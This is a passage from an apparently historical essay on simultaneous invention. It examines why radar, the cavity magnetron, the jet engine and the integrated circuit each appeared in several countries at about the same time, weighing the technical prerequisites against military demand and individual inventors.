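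Britain's first set needed hardly any of this. Arnold Wilkins, Watson-Watt's assistant, estimated that a bomber with a wingspan of about 25 m would best reflect radio waves twice that length, so the team used a wavelength of 50 m. They started with equipment for sounding the ionosphere that gave about 1 kW, built a much more powerful transmitter, and had a working radar less than four months after their first trial with an aircraft. That speed suggests that someone who wanted such a crude set could probably have built one around 1930, about five years earlier.

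The career of Leo Young, an engineer at the Naval Research Laboratory, makes a wait of that length more plausible. In 1924 he helped build the pulse transmitter that Breit and Tuve used, and in 1930 he was one of two people who noticed an aircraft disturbing a radio signal. By then he knew about both pulses and the effect of aircraft on radio signals, but he proposed using pulses to detect aircraft only after the navy had failed to adopt the continuous-wave system. His colleague Robert Page got a pulse set working in December 1934.

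### Echoes that nobody followed up

The idea of finding things by radio echo is much older than any of these programmes. In 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer, a 22-year-old German inventor, demonstrated the telemobiloscope, a device for preventing collisions at sea. Koch (2023), in *The Radar Festival on the Rhine*, calls it the original radar. An electric spark sent out a beam of radio waves. Waves reflected by a ship lowered the electrical resistance of a detector called a coherer, which made a bell ring. The device worked at up to 3 km. Hülsmeyer patented it, along with a way to estimate a ship's distance from the angle of the beam as seen from a tower. The naval authorities weren't interested, and he never put it into production.

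Thirty years passed before anyone took the idea much further, but radar against aircraft was not yet possible at the start of that period. In 1904 nobody could amplify a weak radio signal, because the triode valve did not exist, or time an echo to a millionth of a second. The telemobiloscope is evidence that the idea was easy to have, and perhaps that a 3 km fog alarm for ships lacked buyers, but it is weak evidence of when radar against aircraft became possible. Henri Gutton, who designed a similar detector for ships in France in 1934, had never heard of Hülsmeyer, according to *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013).

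The American observations of 1922 are better evidence that demand was missing. In September, Leo Young and Albert Hoyt Taylor were testing a radio link across the Potomac River when a steamer crossed the beam, and the signal repeatedly rose to nearly double its strength and then almost vanished. Within weeks they wrote to the navy, suggesting that a line of such links could warn of enemy ships entering a harbour at night. The alarm needed only the equipment they had used in the test, but the navy did not pursue it.

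Nothing more happened until June 1930, when Young and Lawrence Hyland saw the same flutter from an aircraft overhead. This time Taylor ran more tests, sent an 11-page report in November, and arranged a demonstration a month later. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*, the transmitter and receiver had to stand so far apart that the system could never fit on a ship.

France had a similar false start. In 1925 Pierre David noticed that the ignition systems of passing aircraft disturbed his radio receiver, and he tried to find aircraft by listening for the noise. In 1927 he picked up some at 3 km and others not at all. He realised that airlines and air forces would soon shield their engines, because the noise spoiled their own radios. So in June 1928 he deposited a sealed note proposing to shine radio waves on an aircraft and detect what came back. Yves Blanchard, writing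 in the same issue of the URSI bulletin, blames the delay that followed on the lack of a clearly stated military need. In 1931 two British army engineers, W. A. S. Butement and P. E. Pollard, proposed detecting ships with pulses at a wavelength of 50 cm and did preliminary experiments, but the War Office did not take up their memorandum.

Butement and Pollard would soon have run short of power, since there was no strong source at 50 cm in 1931, but David's method and the harbour alarm used existing equipment. In 1932 engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, also noticed the aircraft effect, and they published it in March 1933. The navy filed for a patent to protect its claim, and David got permission to resume work on the idea that officials had not pursued in 1928. France now funded it, and several other countries funded similar ideas over the next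 two years.

### Bombers and rearmament

The main change for these officials between 1928 and 1935 was the bomber. By then aircraft could carry heavy loads over long distances, and in November 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". Hitler came to power two months later and Germany rearmed. Galati and van Genderen think this gave military radar a "tremendous push".

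Before radar, the best way to detect a distant bomber was to listen for its engines, and several armies relied on big concrete mirrors or horns to collect the sound. At best these detected bombers about 20 miles away, a distance a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour would cover in six minutes. A radar with a range of 80 miles, which the British soon achieved, gave 24 minutes of warning.

In Britain the Air Ministry set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard in 1934 to look for any science that might help against bombers. The ministry had offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with a ray at 100 yards, and in January 1935 an official asked Watson-Watt whether radio could work as a death ray. Wilkins calculated that it would need far too much energy. Watson-Watt reported this and added that detecting aircraft by radio looked more promising. On 26 February, near Daventry, the two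 men detected a bomber by a BBC transmitter's radio waves reflecting off it, and the ministry released funding. The death-ray question was luck, but the committee was already searching, and someone would probably have suggested radio detection to it before long.

The threat of bombing can't explain every programme, however. Kühnhold worked for the German navy and came to radio pulses from trying to locate ships by underwater sound. Gutton's company fitted his civilian device to the liner *Normandie* in 1935 to detect obstacles. The Americans built the first pulse set, though no foreign air force could reach their cities in 1934. These teams had different customers but worked at about the same time with much the same valves, as one would expect if supply set the date.

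Demand better explains how quickly governments funded and deployed radar after the first sets were built. Watson notes that the United States was slow to see the importance of radar and to fund its full development, while Britain embraced it at once. The American navy took just over four years to get from its first pulse set to one installed on a battleship, but Britain had a working chain of coastal stations in under three years from its first pulse set.

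Watson admired Louis Brown's *A Radar History of World War II* (1999) and drew on it heavily, but thought that military needs often dominated the account. He is probably right to be wary of using those needs to explain when the first working sets appeared. Swords instead emphasized the people who "went ahead and discovered experimentally" that aircraft and ships reflect radio waves strongly enough to be detected. That knowledge was also a prerequisite, and the Americans had it for aircraft by 1930.

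Supply seems to have determined when compact radar appeared, to within a year or two, while demand seems to have determined whether anyone developed the crude kind and how quickly laboratory sets were turned into working defences. Luck alone is a poor explanation, because governments began paying for this work within a few years of each other, after three decades in which hardly anyone had.

### Where the programmes differed

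Radar can work at many wavelengths, and the eight countries used a range of them. Britain's Chain Home stations used about 5 to 15 m, the Soviet sets about 4 to 5 m, and Japan's first early-warning radar 3 m. The German air force's Freya used 2.4 m, the American navy settled on 1.5 m, and the Dutch used 1.25 m. The Italian naval set used 70 cm, and Germany also had sets at around 50 cm.

The choice of wavelength matters because an antenna must be many wavelengths across to form a narrow beam. At a wavelength of 50 cm, a dish 3 m wide produces a beam of about 10 degrees, but at 13 m, a beam that narrow would need an antenna nearly 80 m wide. Short waves therefore made it possible to aim, although it was easier to get enough power at long wavelengths.

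The two systems therefore differed in accuracy. GEMA's set, demonstrated in September 1935, measured distance to within 50 m and direction to within a tenth of a degree. Chain Home's bearings could be wrong by 12 degrees, which would place an aircraft 100 km away about 20 km to one side. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Newsletter 2017 Spring* (2017) describes Chain Home as technically primitive because it flooded the sky with radio waves from fixed masts.

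But Britain was quicker to build radar into a system for directing fighters. Station operators telephoned their observations to a central room, where staff combined the reports and discarded errors, and controllers on the ground then guided fighter pilots by radio. Tizard had arranged trials of this kind of interception in 1936, before there was a chain of stations to supply the information. The physicists and engineers persuaded Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, to organise his squadrons around their work. *How Britain was saved by radar*, a book review in Physics World, argues that asking who invented radar is as futile as asking which vote won an election, and that it is more interesting to ask who made it a weapon that mattered.

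The American army had good radar equipment in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, and its operators saw the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor. The officer who took their call assumed the aircraft were American bombers. The army had no organisation that could use the warning.

Historians disagree about how far Britain led in radar. Galati and van Genderen quote the radar engineer Merrill Skolnik, who thought Britain and the United States did better because civilians directed their military research, while soldiers directed it in Germany, Japan and Italy. They object that wartime Germany developed some of the most advanced radar in the world. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* also rejects the claims that Watson-Watt was the sole inventor, that radar was pivotal in the Battle of Britain, and that Germany learned the value of radar from British sets after 1940. The dates clearly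 support the paper on this last point.

Politics also made the programmes differ. Watson writes that Hitler considered radar defensive and gave priority to offensive equipment. In the Soviet Union, Pavel Oshchepkov had outlined a radio defence against aircraft in 1933, more than a year before Watson-Watt's report. In 1937 Stalin's purges reached the Leningrad laboratories, the head of air defence was shot, and a court sentenced Oshchepkov to ten years in a labour camp. The Red Army's signals institute took over his laboratory, and his pulse radar was ready for field tests in 1939. Losing Oshchepkov did not stop Soviet radar, though it may have delayed it by a year or two.

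The argument that individual inventors are replaceable needs qualifying when programmes are secret. If Watson-Watt had died in 1934, the Americans and the Germans would still have had radar by 1935. But neither would have told the British, so the date Britain got radar depended on its own people. Butement and Pollard might have been able to replace Watson-Watt, though perhaps not before the summer of 1940.

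### The cavity magnetron

Every country wanted wavelengths of about 10 cm, which would let a small antenna on an aircraft form a sharp beam, but for years nobody could generate enough power at that wavelength. The cavity magnetron solved the problem. In a magnetron, a magnetic field bends the paths of electrons leaving a central cathode so that they circle it instead of flying straight to the surrounding anode. In the cavity version, the anode is a copper block with several hollows cut in it, each connected to the central space by a slot. As the electrons sweep past, the hollows resonate, much as a bottle does when someone blows across its mouth, and give off strong microwaves.

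Albert Hull of General Electric worked on the magnetron from about 1917, hoping to get round a patent on the triode. August Žáček in Czechoslovakia and Erich Habann in Germany each used one to produce radio waves in 1924. In Japan in the late 1920s, Okabe reached wavelengths of 12 cm and then 5.6 cm by splitting the anode, and an American journal published the results in 1928. During the 1930s engineers at CSF, Philips and the British company GEC divided the anode into more and more parts. They argued about the theory in print, and the French and British visited each other's laboratories. The field was open and international, with about 2,000 patents between 1920 and 1945, so the groups that reached the cavity design had a lot of knowledge in common.

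Blanchard and his co-authors found the idea of the cavity magnetron in patents by Arthur Samuel at Bell Laboratories in 1934 and by Hans Hollmann in Germany in 1935. Three groups then each built a cavity magnetron that produced several hundred watts.

| Group | Date | Cavities | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alekseev and Malairov, Leningrad | 1936–37 | 4 | 300 W at 9 cm |
| Nakajima and colleagues, Japan | April 1939 | 8 | 500 W at 10 cm |
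| Randall and Boot, Birmingham | February 1940 | 6 | 400 W at about 10 cm |

John Randall and Harry Boot did not know about the Japanese and Russian magnetrons when they built theirs. The Japanese worked under military secrecy, and *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar* (Grant, 2024) reports that the Russians published only in 1940. All three teams made working devices on the same principle, the second about two years after the first and the third about ten months after that. This is about as good an example of three independent inventions as the history of technology offers. When Shigeru Nakajima visited the Science Museum in London in 1953, he could not at first tell a British magnetron of 1940 from his own.

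The Russians could get no more power without burning out the cathode. A thick, oxide-coated cathode solved this problem. Such cathodes were already common in ordinary valves, but magnetron designers had stuck to thin tungsten wires. Eric Megaw of GEC later explained that most experts believed more than four segments were useless, and a small cathode worked well with a few segments, so nobody had a reason to try many segments with a large cathode. The necessary technology was available, but a mistaken belief delayed its use.

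In 1939 Gutton built an eight-segment magnetron with an oxide cathode, which reached 1 kW at 16 cm. His colleague Maurice Ponte carried samples to GEC in May 1940, days before the German army broke through French defences. There Megaw combined the French cathode with the cavity design from Birmingham and reached 15 kW within weeks. In September a British mission showed one of his magnetrons to American naval officers, whose own microwave valves gave 10 W.

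Germany had the parts and the patent, and Blanchard and colleagues report that engineers at Telefunken knew of the Leningrad design. But in February 1940, the month of Randall and Boot's first success, Hermann Göring ordered a halt to centimetre radar in favour of longer wavelengths. Three years later, a bomber carrying a British set crashed near Rotterdam, and German engineers copied the set's magnetron.

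## Why did Britain and Germany build jet engines at the same time?

Like radar, the jet engine appeared in Britain and Germany at almost the same time. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, and Hans von Ohain, a physicist just out of the University of Göttingen, each ran one on a test bench in 1937. Most radar came out of government and company laboratories, but each of these engines began with one man who had the idea at 21 or 22 and had never worked for an engine maker. The jet engine is therefore a better test than radar of how much the individual matters.

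Both men built a turbojet. Its compressor, a fast-spinning bladed wheel, squeezes incoming air to several times its normal pressure. Fuel burns steadily in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, another bladed wheel on the same shaft, which takes out just enough work to drive the compressor. The gas finishes expanding in a nozzle at the back and leaves as a fast jet, and throwing it backwards pushes the engine forwards. In an ordinary gas turbine, the turbine takes out as much work as it can, and whatever the compressor doesn't use drives a propeller or a generator.

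### Why the engine had to wait

John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, but for more than a century nobody could get useful power from one. The compressor uses most of the power the turbine produces, so modest losses in both can leave none for anything else.

A calculation shows how sensitive the engine is to the efficiency of its compressor and turbine. If the specific heat of the gas is constant, each part's work is proportional to the change in the gas's temperature. Suppose air enters at 288 K (15 °C), the compressor raises its pressure fourfold, and the gas reaches the turbine at 1,050 K (777 °C). A perfect compressor would warm the air by 288 × (4^0.286 − 1), or 140 K. A real one with an efficiency of *η* warms it by 140/*η*, because it wastes some work churning the air. A perfect turbine would cool the gas by 1,050 × (1 − 4^(−0.286)), or 343 K, and a real one cools it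 by 343 × *η*.

| Efficiency of compressor and turbine | Compressor uses | Turbine delivers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 K | 343 K | 203 K |
| 80% | 175 K | 275 K | 100 K |
| 70% | 200 K | 240 K | 40 K |
| 65% | 215 K | 223 K | 8 K |
| 60% | 233 K | 206 K | −27 K |

At 60% the engine can't even keep itself turning. Raising both efficiencies from 65% to 80% multiplies the useful output by more than twelve.

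In *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, the engineer Cyrus Meher-Homji describes several early gas turbines that produced little or no surplus power. Franz Stolze tested one in Germany between 1900 and 1904, with gas at only 400 °C. At that temperature his compressor would have needed to be over 70% efficient, and it wasn't. Sanford Moss built one for his doctorate at Cornell University, but its compressor needed more power than its turbine delivered. Ægidius Elling's machine, in Norway in 1903, did produce a surplus, but only about 11 horsepower.

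René Armengaud and Charles Lemale made the most serious attempt, in Paris. A company backed them, and Auguste Rateau, a leading expert, designed their compressor, which had 25 impellers. Their machine was supposed to deliver 400 horsepower, but in tests in 1905, with gas at 560 °C, it produced barely enough power to keep itself running.

Compressors were harder to design than turbines. Gas in a turbine flows from high pressure to low and tends to follow the blades. In a compressor it has to flow towards higher pressure, and it easily breaks away from the blades into eddies. Charles Parsons, the inventor of the steam turbine, built an 80-stage compressor in 1899 that reached 70% efficiency, but he shaped the blades much like turbine blades, and in 1908 he stopped making compressors of this type. In the 1920s A. A. Griffith, a scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, used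 research on aeroplane wings to work out how to design each blade as a small wing.

### Whittle's bet on efficiency

Whittle wrote about jet propulsion and gas turbines in a thesis as a flight cadet in 1928. About eighteen months later he saw that he could combine them, and he applied for a patent in January 1930. Whittle (1945) recalled in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* that most engineers assumed the poor efficiencies of existing compressors and turbines were inevitable. He thought that better design could raise them, and that flight gave the engine advantages that a machine on the ground lacked.

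One advantage was the cold air at high altitude. At 217 K, which is typical above 11 km, the 65% engine in the table would have 61 K left over instead of 8 K. The aeroplane's speed would also ram air into the engine, doing some of the compression with little loss. The turbine had only to drive the compressor, so its losses applied to only part of the expansion. With a 90% efficient nozzle, this last advantage raises the 100 K in the table to nearly 120 K.

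For his first engine, Whittle assumed a compressor efficiency of 80%, when the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65%. He also wanted a pressure ratio of about 4 from a single impeller, though he knew of none that had passed 2.5. His critics were closer to the truth about that engine, whose compressor performed far below expectations. His company, Power Jets, reached 80% at a ratio of 4 only with its last engine, well into the war. The first engine still ran, because an engine can run with a much less efficient compressor than it needs for flight. In 1938 a redesigned turbine reached 84% efficiency. With a turbine that efficient and gas at 1,050 K, a compressor efficiency of only about 49% is enough to keep an engine turning.

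### The two chronologies

| | Whittle | Von Ohain |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of the turbojet | Late 1929 | Autumn 1933 |
| Financial backing | March 1936, Power Jets | April 1936, the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel |
| First run | 12 April 1937, on liquid fuel | March or September 1937, on hydrogen |
| First run on liquid fuel | The same | 1938 |
| First flight | 15 May 1941, Gloster E.28/39 | 27 August 1939, Heinkel He 178 |

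Von Ohain began with a model, which he paid for himself. Max Hahn, the mechanic at the garage that serviced his car, built it. The model could not run unaided, but it reduced the load on its starter motor. His professor, Robert Pohl, then wrote to Heinkel, who hired von Ohain and Hahn. Heinkel wanted an engine on the bench within a year, so von Ohain put off the problem of burning liquid fuel and used hydrogen, which burns so fast and easily that the combustor caused no problems.

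The date of that run is uncertain. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002) puts it in March 1937, a month before Whittle's. Meher-Homji puts it in the spring, with work on a liquid-fuel combustor starting in May. Ian Whittle, the inventor's son, prefers September in the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*. Some popular accounts are careless, such as one in Flight Journal that has both engines running in April. Whichever date is right, the two runs were less than six months apart, and Whittle's engine was the first to run on the kind of fuel an aeroplane would carry.

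Neither engine was close to ready to fly. Whittle's repeatedly ran out of control because fuel had pooled in the combustion chamber. By August it had reached 13,600 revolutions per minute, against a design speed of 17,750.

### What von Ohain knew

The Air Ministry did not keep Whittle's patent secret, so the patent office published it in April 1931. Whittle's son Ian writes that the German Trade Commission in London bought copies and distributed them to research institutes and to aircraft and engine firms. He has an interest in showing that his father was first, but anybody could have bought a copy.

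Accounts conflict on whether von Ohain knew of Whittle's work. According to *Das Jet-Zeitalter begann in Göttingen* (2011), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), he knew nothing of it. But according to *A Birthday, One Hundred Years Ago* (2011), from Wright State University Libraries, whose archive holds papers of both men, he heard of Whittle's patent when he applied for his own. *Hans-Joachim Pabst von Ohain*, from the German patent office (DPMA), dates that application to 1936 and explains that the office granted the patent in 1937 because the two concepts differed. The examiners could hardly have decided that without comparing them, so von Ohain probably knew by then that Whittle had a patent.

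Von Ohain had already designed his engine and had his model by then. The layouts also differ. Whittle's patent drawing has air flowing along the shaft through two rows of blades and then outwards through an impeller, with an axial turbine behind. Von Ohain set an outward-flow compressor back to back with an inward-flow turbine. The drawing would not have helped him much anyway, since it did not show how to make a compressor efficient or how to burn enough fuel in a small space. Thomas Hancock had samples of rubber that proved vulcanisation worked, but von Ohain had no such proof for the turbojet, because none had run anywhere in 1936. Whittle and von Ohain became friends after the war, and The Guardian's *The jet set's other pioneer* (1998) recounts that both accepted they had worked independently.

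### The other jet pioneers

Several other people were working on similar engines in the same years, and they got very different distances.

| Inventor | First proposal | Engine | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxime Guillaume, France | 1921 | Turbojet | A patent only |
| A. A. Griffith, Britain | 1920s | Gas turbine driving a propeller | Test compressors at Farnborough in the late 1930s |
| Secondo Campini, Italy | Early 1930s | Piston engine driving a compressor, with a jet | Flew in August 1940 |
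| Alf Lysholm, Sweden | Early 1930s | Gas turbine and turbojet | Experimental units with unstable compressors |
| György Jendrassik, Hungary | 1930s | Gas turbine, then a propeller engine | A 100-horsepower turbine ran in 1937, the propeller engine in 1940 |
| Herbert Wagner, Germany | 1935–36 | Turbojet | A test engine under development by 1938 |
| Arkhip Lyulka, Soviet Union | 1937 | Turbojet | Unfinished when Germany invaded in 1941 |

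Guillaume's patent shows that the idea was available in 1921, when nobody could have built a useful engine from it. Campini's aeroplane was a different invention and a dead end, because it used a piston engine where a turbojet uses a turbine. According to Meher-Homji, Whittle had proposed the same arrangement in his 1928 thesis, before he replaced the piston engine with a turbine.

Jendrassik's first small turbine was not an aircraft engine, and the Swiss firm Brown Boveri was also building industrial gas turbines by 1939. Military demand alone does not explain why power-station engineers succeeded in the same few years as jet engine builders, but better compressors explain both successes.

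### Theory ahead of failure

Edward Constant's *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) gives the best-known explanation of why these people wanted a jet, which compressors do not explain. Engineers usually look for a new kind of machine when the old one fails or stops improving. But piston engines still worked and were improving, and according to Meher-Homji their power rose tenfold between 1925 and 1945. Constant argued that a few people who knew aerodynamic theory saw that the piston engine and propeller would fail at speeds nobody had yet reached. The same theory suggested that compressors and turbines could be much more efficient. He called this a "presumptive anomaly", a failure that theory predicts before anyone meets it in practice.

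A propeller wastes much of its power when its tips move well above the speed of sound, because shock waves form on the blades. The tip of a propeller 3 m across, turning 1,700 times a minute, moves around its circle at about 267 m/s. On an aeroplane flying at 440 miles an hour (197 m/s), the tip also moves forward at right angles to that motion, so its total speed through the air is about 332 m/s, just under the speed of sound at sea level. At 600 miles an hour, its total speed is about 378 m/s, well over the speed of sound.

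Piston engines also had trouble at high speed, because the power an aeroplane needs at a given height rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* describes an Italian racer that set a record of 440 miles an hour in 1934 with 2,800 horsepower from two 12-cylinder engines mounted back to back. The racer would have needed about 7,100 horsepower to reach 600 miles an hour, even without the problems that arise near the speed of sound.

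Streamlining gave engineers reason to consider such speeds. In 1929 the Cambridge engineer Melvill Jones calculated how much faster aeroplanes could fly if their drag were near the theoretical minimum. Whittle designed his first engine for a small, highly streamlined aeroplane flying at 600 miles an hour and 70,000 feet. The order of events fits Constant's account, since the fastest aircraft began to meet these effects in practice only around 1939, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter on American jet research.

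Constant's theory fits von Ohain less well. Von Ohain turned against propellers after a flight in a Junkers airliner, because he felt the noise and rattling spoiled the elegance of flying. His calculations for a 500-mile-an-hour aeroplane came later, in 1934. But Heinkel, who paid for the engine, was obsessed with speed, so the theory may apply better to the backer than to the inventor. It also helps explain why the first jets came from outside the engine industry, whose firms were selling better piston engines every year.

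### Blades that could stand the heat

The turbine blades also had to withstand great force and heat. In Whittle's first engine, they circled at a radius of 7 inches and a full speed of 17,750 revolutions per minute. At that speed, each gram of blade would have pulled outwards as hard as a weight of about 60 kg, in gas hot enough to soften ordinary steel. In *A Wrack Behind*, Kings Norton, an engineer who knew Whittle well, wrote that engineers generally accepted that a lack of suitable materials had held back the gas turbine.

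When alloys became good enough for a jet engine depends on how long the engine has to last. Whittle built his first turbine from Stayblade, a British heat-resisting steel, and used a better one, Rex 78, for the blades of the engine that flew in 1941. Hastelloy B and Nimonic 80, which were better still, reached British jet engines only from 1942, after the first flights, and improved the life and thrust of engines that already worked.

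Engineers could also partly do without heat-resistant alloys. Germany was short of nickel, cobalt and molybdenum, so Anselm Franz's team at Junkers designed the Jumo 004B, the first mass-produced jet engine, with hot parts of aluminium-coated mild steel and hollow blades cooled by air from the compressor. The complete engine contained less than 5 lb of chromium.

Hotter gas still makes a large difference. With a compressor efficiency of 70%, as good as Parsons's of 1899, and a turbine efficiency of 75%, the calculation above gives a surplus of about 4 K at Armengaud and Lemale's 560 °C and 57 K at 777 °C. Steels for the higher temperature developed gradually, mostly after the First World War and partly for engine valves and for superchargers driven by hot exhaust. An engine that could run for a few minutes was therefore probably possible by about 1930, and conceivably some years earlier.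 The date is imprecise because efficiency and temperature both improved slowly, and a gain in one could make up for a shortfall in the other.

### The lean years

If the turbojet was possible by about 1930, Whittle thought of it almost at once, and the seven-year delay before an engine ran needs another explanation. Officials had an unfavourable 1919 report on aircraft gas turbines by W. J. Stern, which assumed heavy industrial equipment, including 1,250 lb for fuel pumps and gears. Griffith assessed Whittle's proposal, thought it would not work, and preferred a more complicated engine of his own. Engineering firms turned Whittle down in 1930, in the middle of a depression. In 1935 he let the patent lapse rather than pay the £5 renewal fee, which the Air Ministry had declined to cover.

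Then two former air force officers, Rolf Dudley Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, found Whittle a firm of investment bankers. Power Jets started in March 1936 with £2,000. Whittle could not afford to test the parts separately, so he built a whole engine, and it ran thirteen months later. Von Ohain's engine took eleven months and about $20,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*. That was roughly £4,000 at the time, and both sums were small for a new kind of engine.

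Armengaud and Lemale had far better support than the jet engine projects of the mid-1930s, but the machine they built thirty years earlier had no useful output. Money could not have produced a jet engine in 1905, but a little was enough by the mid-1930s. This is good evidence that the prerequisites set the earliest possible date and funding decided what happened after that.

Official indifference seems to have delayed the first run of Whittle's engine by two or three years. Air Force Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) puts the delay at "five critical years", which is probably too long for the first run. Steels and compressors were improving during those years, and Whittle, who was a 22-year-old pilot when he applied for the patent, spent part of them studying engineering at Cambridge.

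Money had a clearer effect on the time between an engine's first run and its first flight. Heinkel's aeroplane flew about two years after von Ohain's engine first ran, but Whittle's engine took four years to get from first run to flight. The Air Ministry did not order an engine for flight until the summer of 1939. Whittle's team had combustion problems until October 1940, while von Ohain, supported by Heinkel's workshops, had a good liquid-fuel combustor by 1938. Von Ohain told his *Guardian* obituarist that he would never have finished a jet engine if he had faced Whittle's struggle.

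Kings Norton wrote in 1947 that without Whittle the jet would still have come, but "much later", and that Britain would not have thought seriously about jets until German ones forced it to. He was Whittle's friend and was advising the commission that decided Whittle's reward, so he had reason to be generous. But he also reported that the Farnborough team had been working on a propeller engine and switched to jets because of Whittle's success. If so, Britain had no independent second inventor close behind, and losing Whittle would have delayed its jet engine by several years.

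Losing von Ohain would have mattered less to Germany. Wagner's team at Junkers had started separately, and in 1938 two officials at the German Air Ministry, Helmut Schelp and Hans Mauch, began pressing engine makers to develop jets. According to Ian Whittle, the ministry did not know about Heinkel's project. Its programme produced Franz's Jumo 004, the engine of the Messerschmitt 262 fighter, which entered service in 1944. Heinkel's jet fighter, with von Ohain's engines, flew in 1941 but never went into production.

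## Why did Kilby and Noyce reach the integrated circuit within months of each other?

Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments in Dallas, wrote down a design for an integrated circuit, or chip, on 24 July 1958. Robert Noyce, a physicist at Fairchild Semiconductor in California, wrote down his own on 23 January 1959. Unlike the jet engine, the chip depended on a few manufacturing methods that can be dated fairly clearly, so it is easier to see which methods each man had available.

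### Too many parts to join by hand

An electronic circuit consists of simple parts. Transistors amplify or switch a current, diodes let it pass in only one direction, resistors limit it and capacitors store charge. In the 1950s factories made the parts separately, and workers soldered them together.

Circuits grew quickly, as Kilby recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities* (2000). An American destroyer of 1937 had 60 valves, and one of 1952 had more than 3,200. The transistor, which Bell Labs invented at the end of 1947, was smaller, cooler and more reliable than a valve, so engineers began to design equipment with tens of thousands of parts. In an interview, *Jack Kilby* (2000), he explained that people could imagine useful machines but could not build them, because the number of parts made them too expensive, bulky and unreliable. Engineers called this the "tyranny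 of numbers".

If one soldered joint in 10,000 is bad, a machine with 50,000 joints will have five bad ones on average and less than a 1% chance of having none.

Noyce pointed out in a 1975 interview that part of this labour was absurd (IEEE History Center, *Oral-History:Robert N. Noyce*). Factories made hundreds of transistors at once, in a neat pattern on a slice of silicon, then cut them apart. Workers with tweezers put each one in its own package, and customers wired them back together.

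An integrated circuit avoids this by having all the parts, and ideally their connections, in one piece of semiconductor. Semiconductors such as silicon and germanium conduct better when they contain traces of certain impurities. Some impurities add free electrons, which makes the material n-type, and others leave a shortage of them, which makes it p-type. The boundary between the two types, called a p–n junction, conducts in only one direction, so it works as a diode. Two junctions very close together make a transistor. A plain strip of the material is a resistor, and a junction that is blocking current stores some charge, so it can serve as a capacitor.

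### The dates

| Date | Person | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 1949 | Werner Jacobi, Siemens | Applied for a patent on an amplifier with several transistors on one piece of semiconductor |
| May 1952 | Geoffrey Dummer, a British government radar laboratory | Proposed electronic equipment in a solid block |
| 1 December 1957 | Jean Hoerni, Fairchild | Wrote down the planar process |
| 24 July 1958 | Kilby | Wrote down his idea for the integrated circuit |
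| 12 September 1958 | Kilby | Ran the first one |
| 23 January 1959 | Noyce | Wrote down his version |
| 6 February 1959 | Kilby | Applied for a patent |
| 22 April 1959 | Kurt Lehovec, Sprague Electric | Applied for a patent on isolating the parts of a chip |
| 1 May 1959 | Hoerni | Applied for a patent on the planar process |
| 30 July 1959 | Noyce | Applied for a patent |
| May 1960 | Jay Last's team, Fairchild | Ran the first planar integrated circuits |

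Kilby and Noyce recorded their ideas in their notebooks six months apart and filed for patents six months apart. But their companies' first working circuits came about twenty months apart, and Fairchild's was a different kind of device.

### The planar process

Fairchild's circuits depended on several methods that engineers had developed since 1954. One was diffusion, which Bell Labs used to make transistors in 1954 and 1955. Engineers heated a slice of semiconductor in a vapour of impurities, and the impurity atoms spread a few thousandths of a millimetre into the surface. Most earlier transistors had their contacts on different faces, and Kilby saw no realistic way to connect many such transistors in one block.

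Oxide masking let engineers choose where the impurities went. Hot silicon forms a layer of silicon dioxide, a kind of glass. In 1955 Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick at Bell Labs found that this layer kept many impurities out, so only the silicon under a hole in the oxide changed type. They published the method in 1957.

Photolithography made the holes small and accurate. Engineers coated the oxide with a film that changes when light hits it, shone light through a patterned mask, washed away part of the film and etched the oxide this exposed. Bell Labs and an American army laboratory were both using such methods on semiconductors by 1957. Noyce worked on his own version at Fairchild, largely independently of Bell Labs, and thought that the transistors Fairchild launched in 1958 were the first on the market made this way.

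Those were mesa transistors, so called because etching left each one shaped like a flat-topped hill. The junctions were exposed on its sides, where dirt could ruin them. When some of Fairchild's transistors failed, engineers found flakes of metal shorting the junctions, according to the Computer History Museum. For several months, workers hit every transistor with a hammer before shipping it to find the bad ones. A metal strip running down the side of a mesa would have caused the same kind of short.

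Hoerni, a Swiss physicist and one of Fairchild's eight founders, proposed leaving the oxide on. Impurities that enter through a hole in the oxide spread sideways as well as down, so the edge of the junction reaches the surface underneath the oxide. Leaving the oxide in place keeps air and dirt off the junction and the top of the slice almost flat. Bell Labs normally stripped the oxide after diffusion because its engineers thought it was contaminated.

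Riordan (2007), in *The Silicon Dioxide Solution*, dates Hoerni's idea to 1 December 1957, a few months after Frosch and Derick's paper. According to History of Information's *Jean Hoerni Invents the "Planar" Manufacturing Process*, Fairchild set the idea aside while it got its first products out. Hoerni returned to it and had a working planar transistor in early 1959.

Hoerni used the oxide to make a more stable transistor, but it was also an excellent insulator that covered the whole slice. Noyce saw that it could carry the wiring. Engineers would cut small holes in the oxide above each part, deposit aluminium over everything, and etch away the excess. The remaining strips would connect the parts and could cross a junction without shorting it. A single set of steps would then make all the connections for every circuit on the slice.

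The parts also had to be electrically separate, or current would leak between them through the silicon. Noyce proposed putting two junctions, facing opposite ways, between neighbouring parts, so that one of them would block current in either direction. Lehovec, a physicist in Massachusetts, had the same idea at about the same time. Noyce had not known of Lehovec's work, and had only written his own idea down. The patent office credited Lehovec after a patent interference, a proceeding to decide who invented first.

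### What Kilby had

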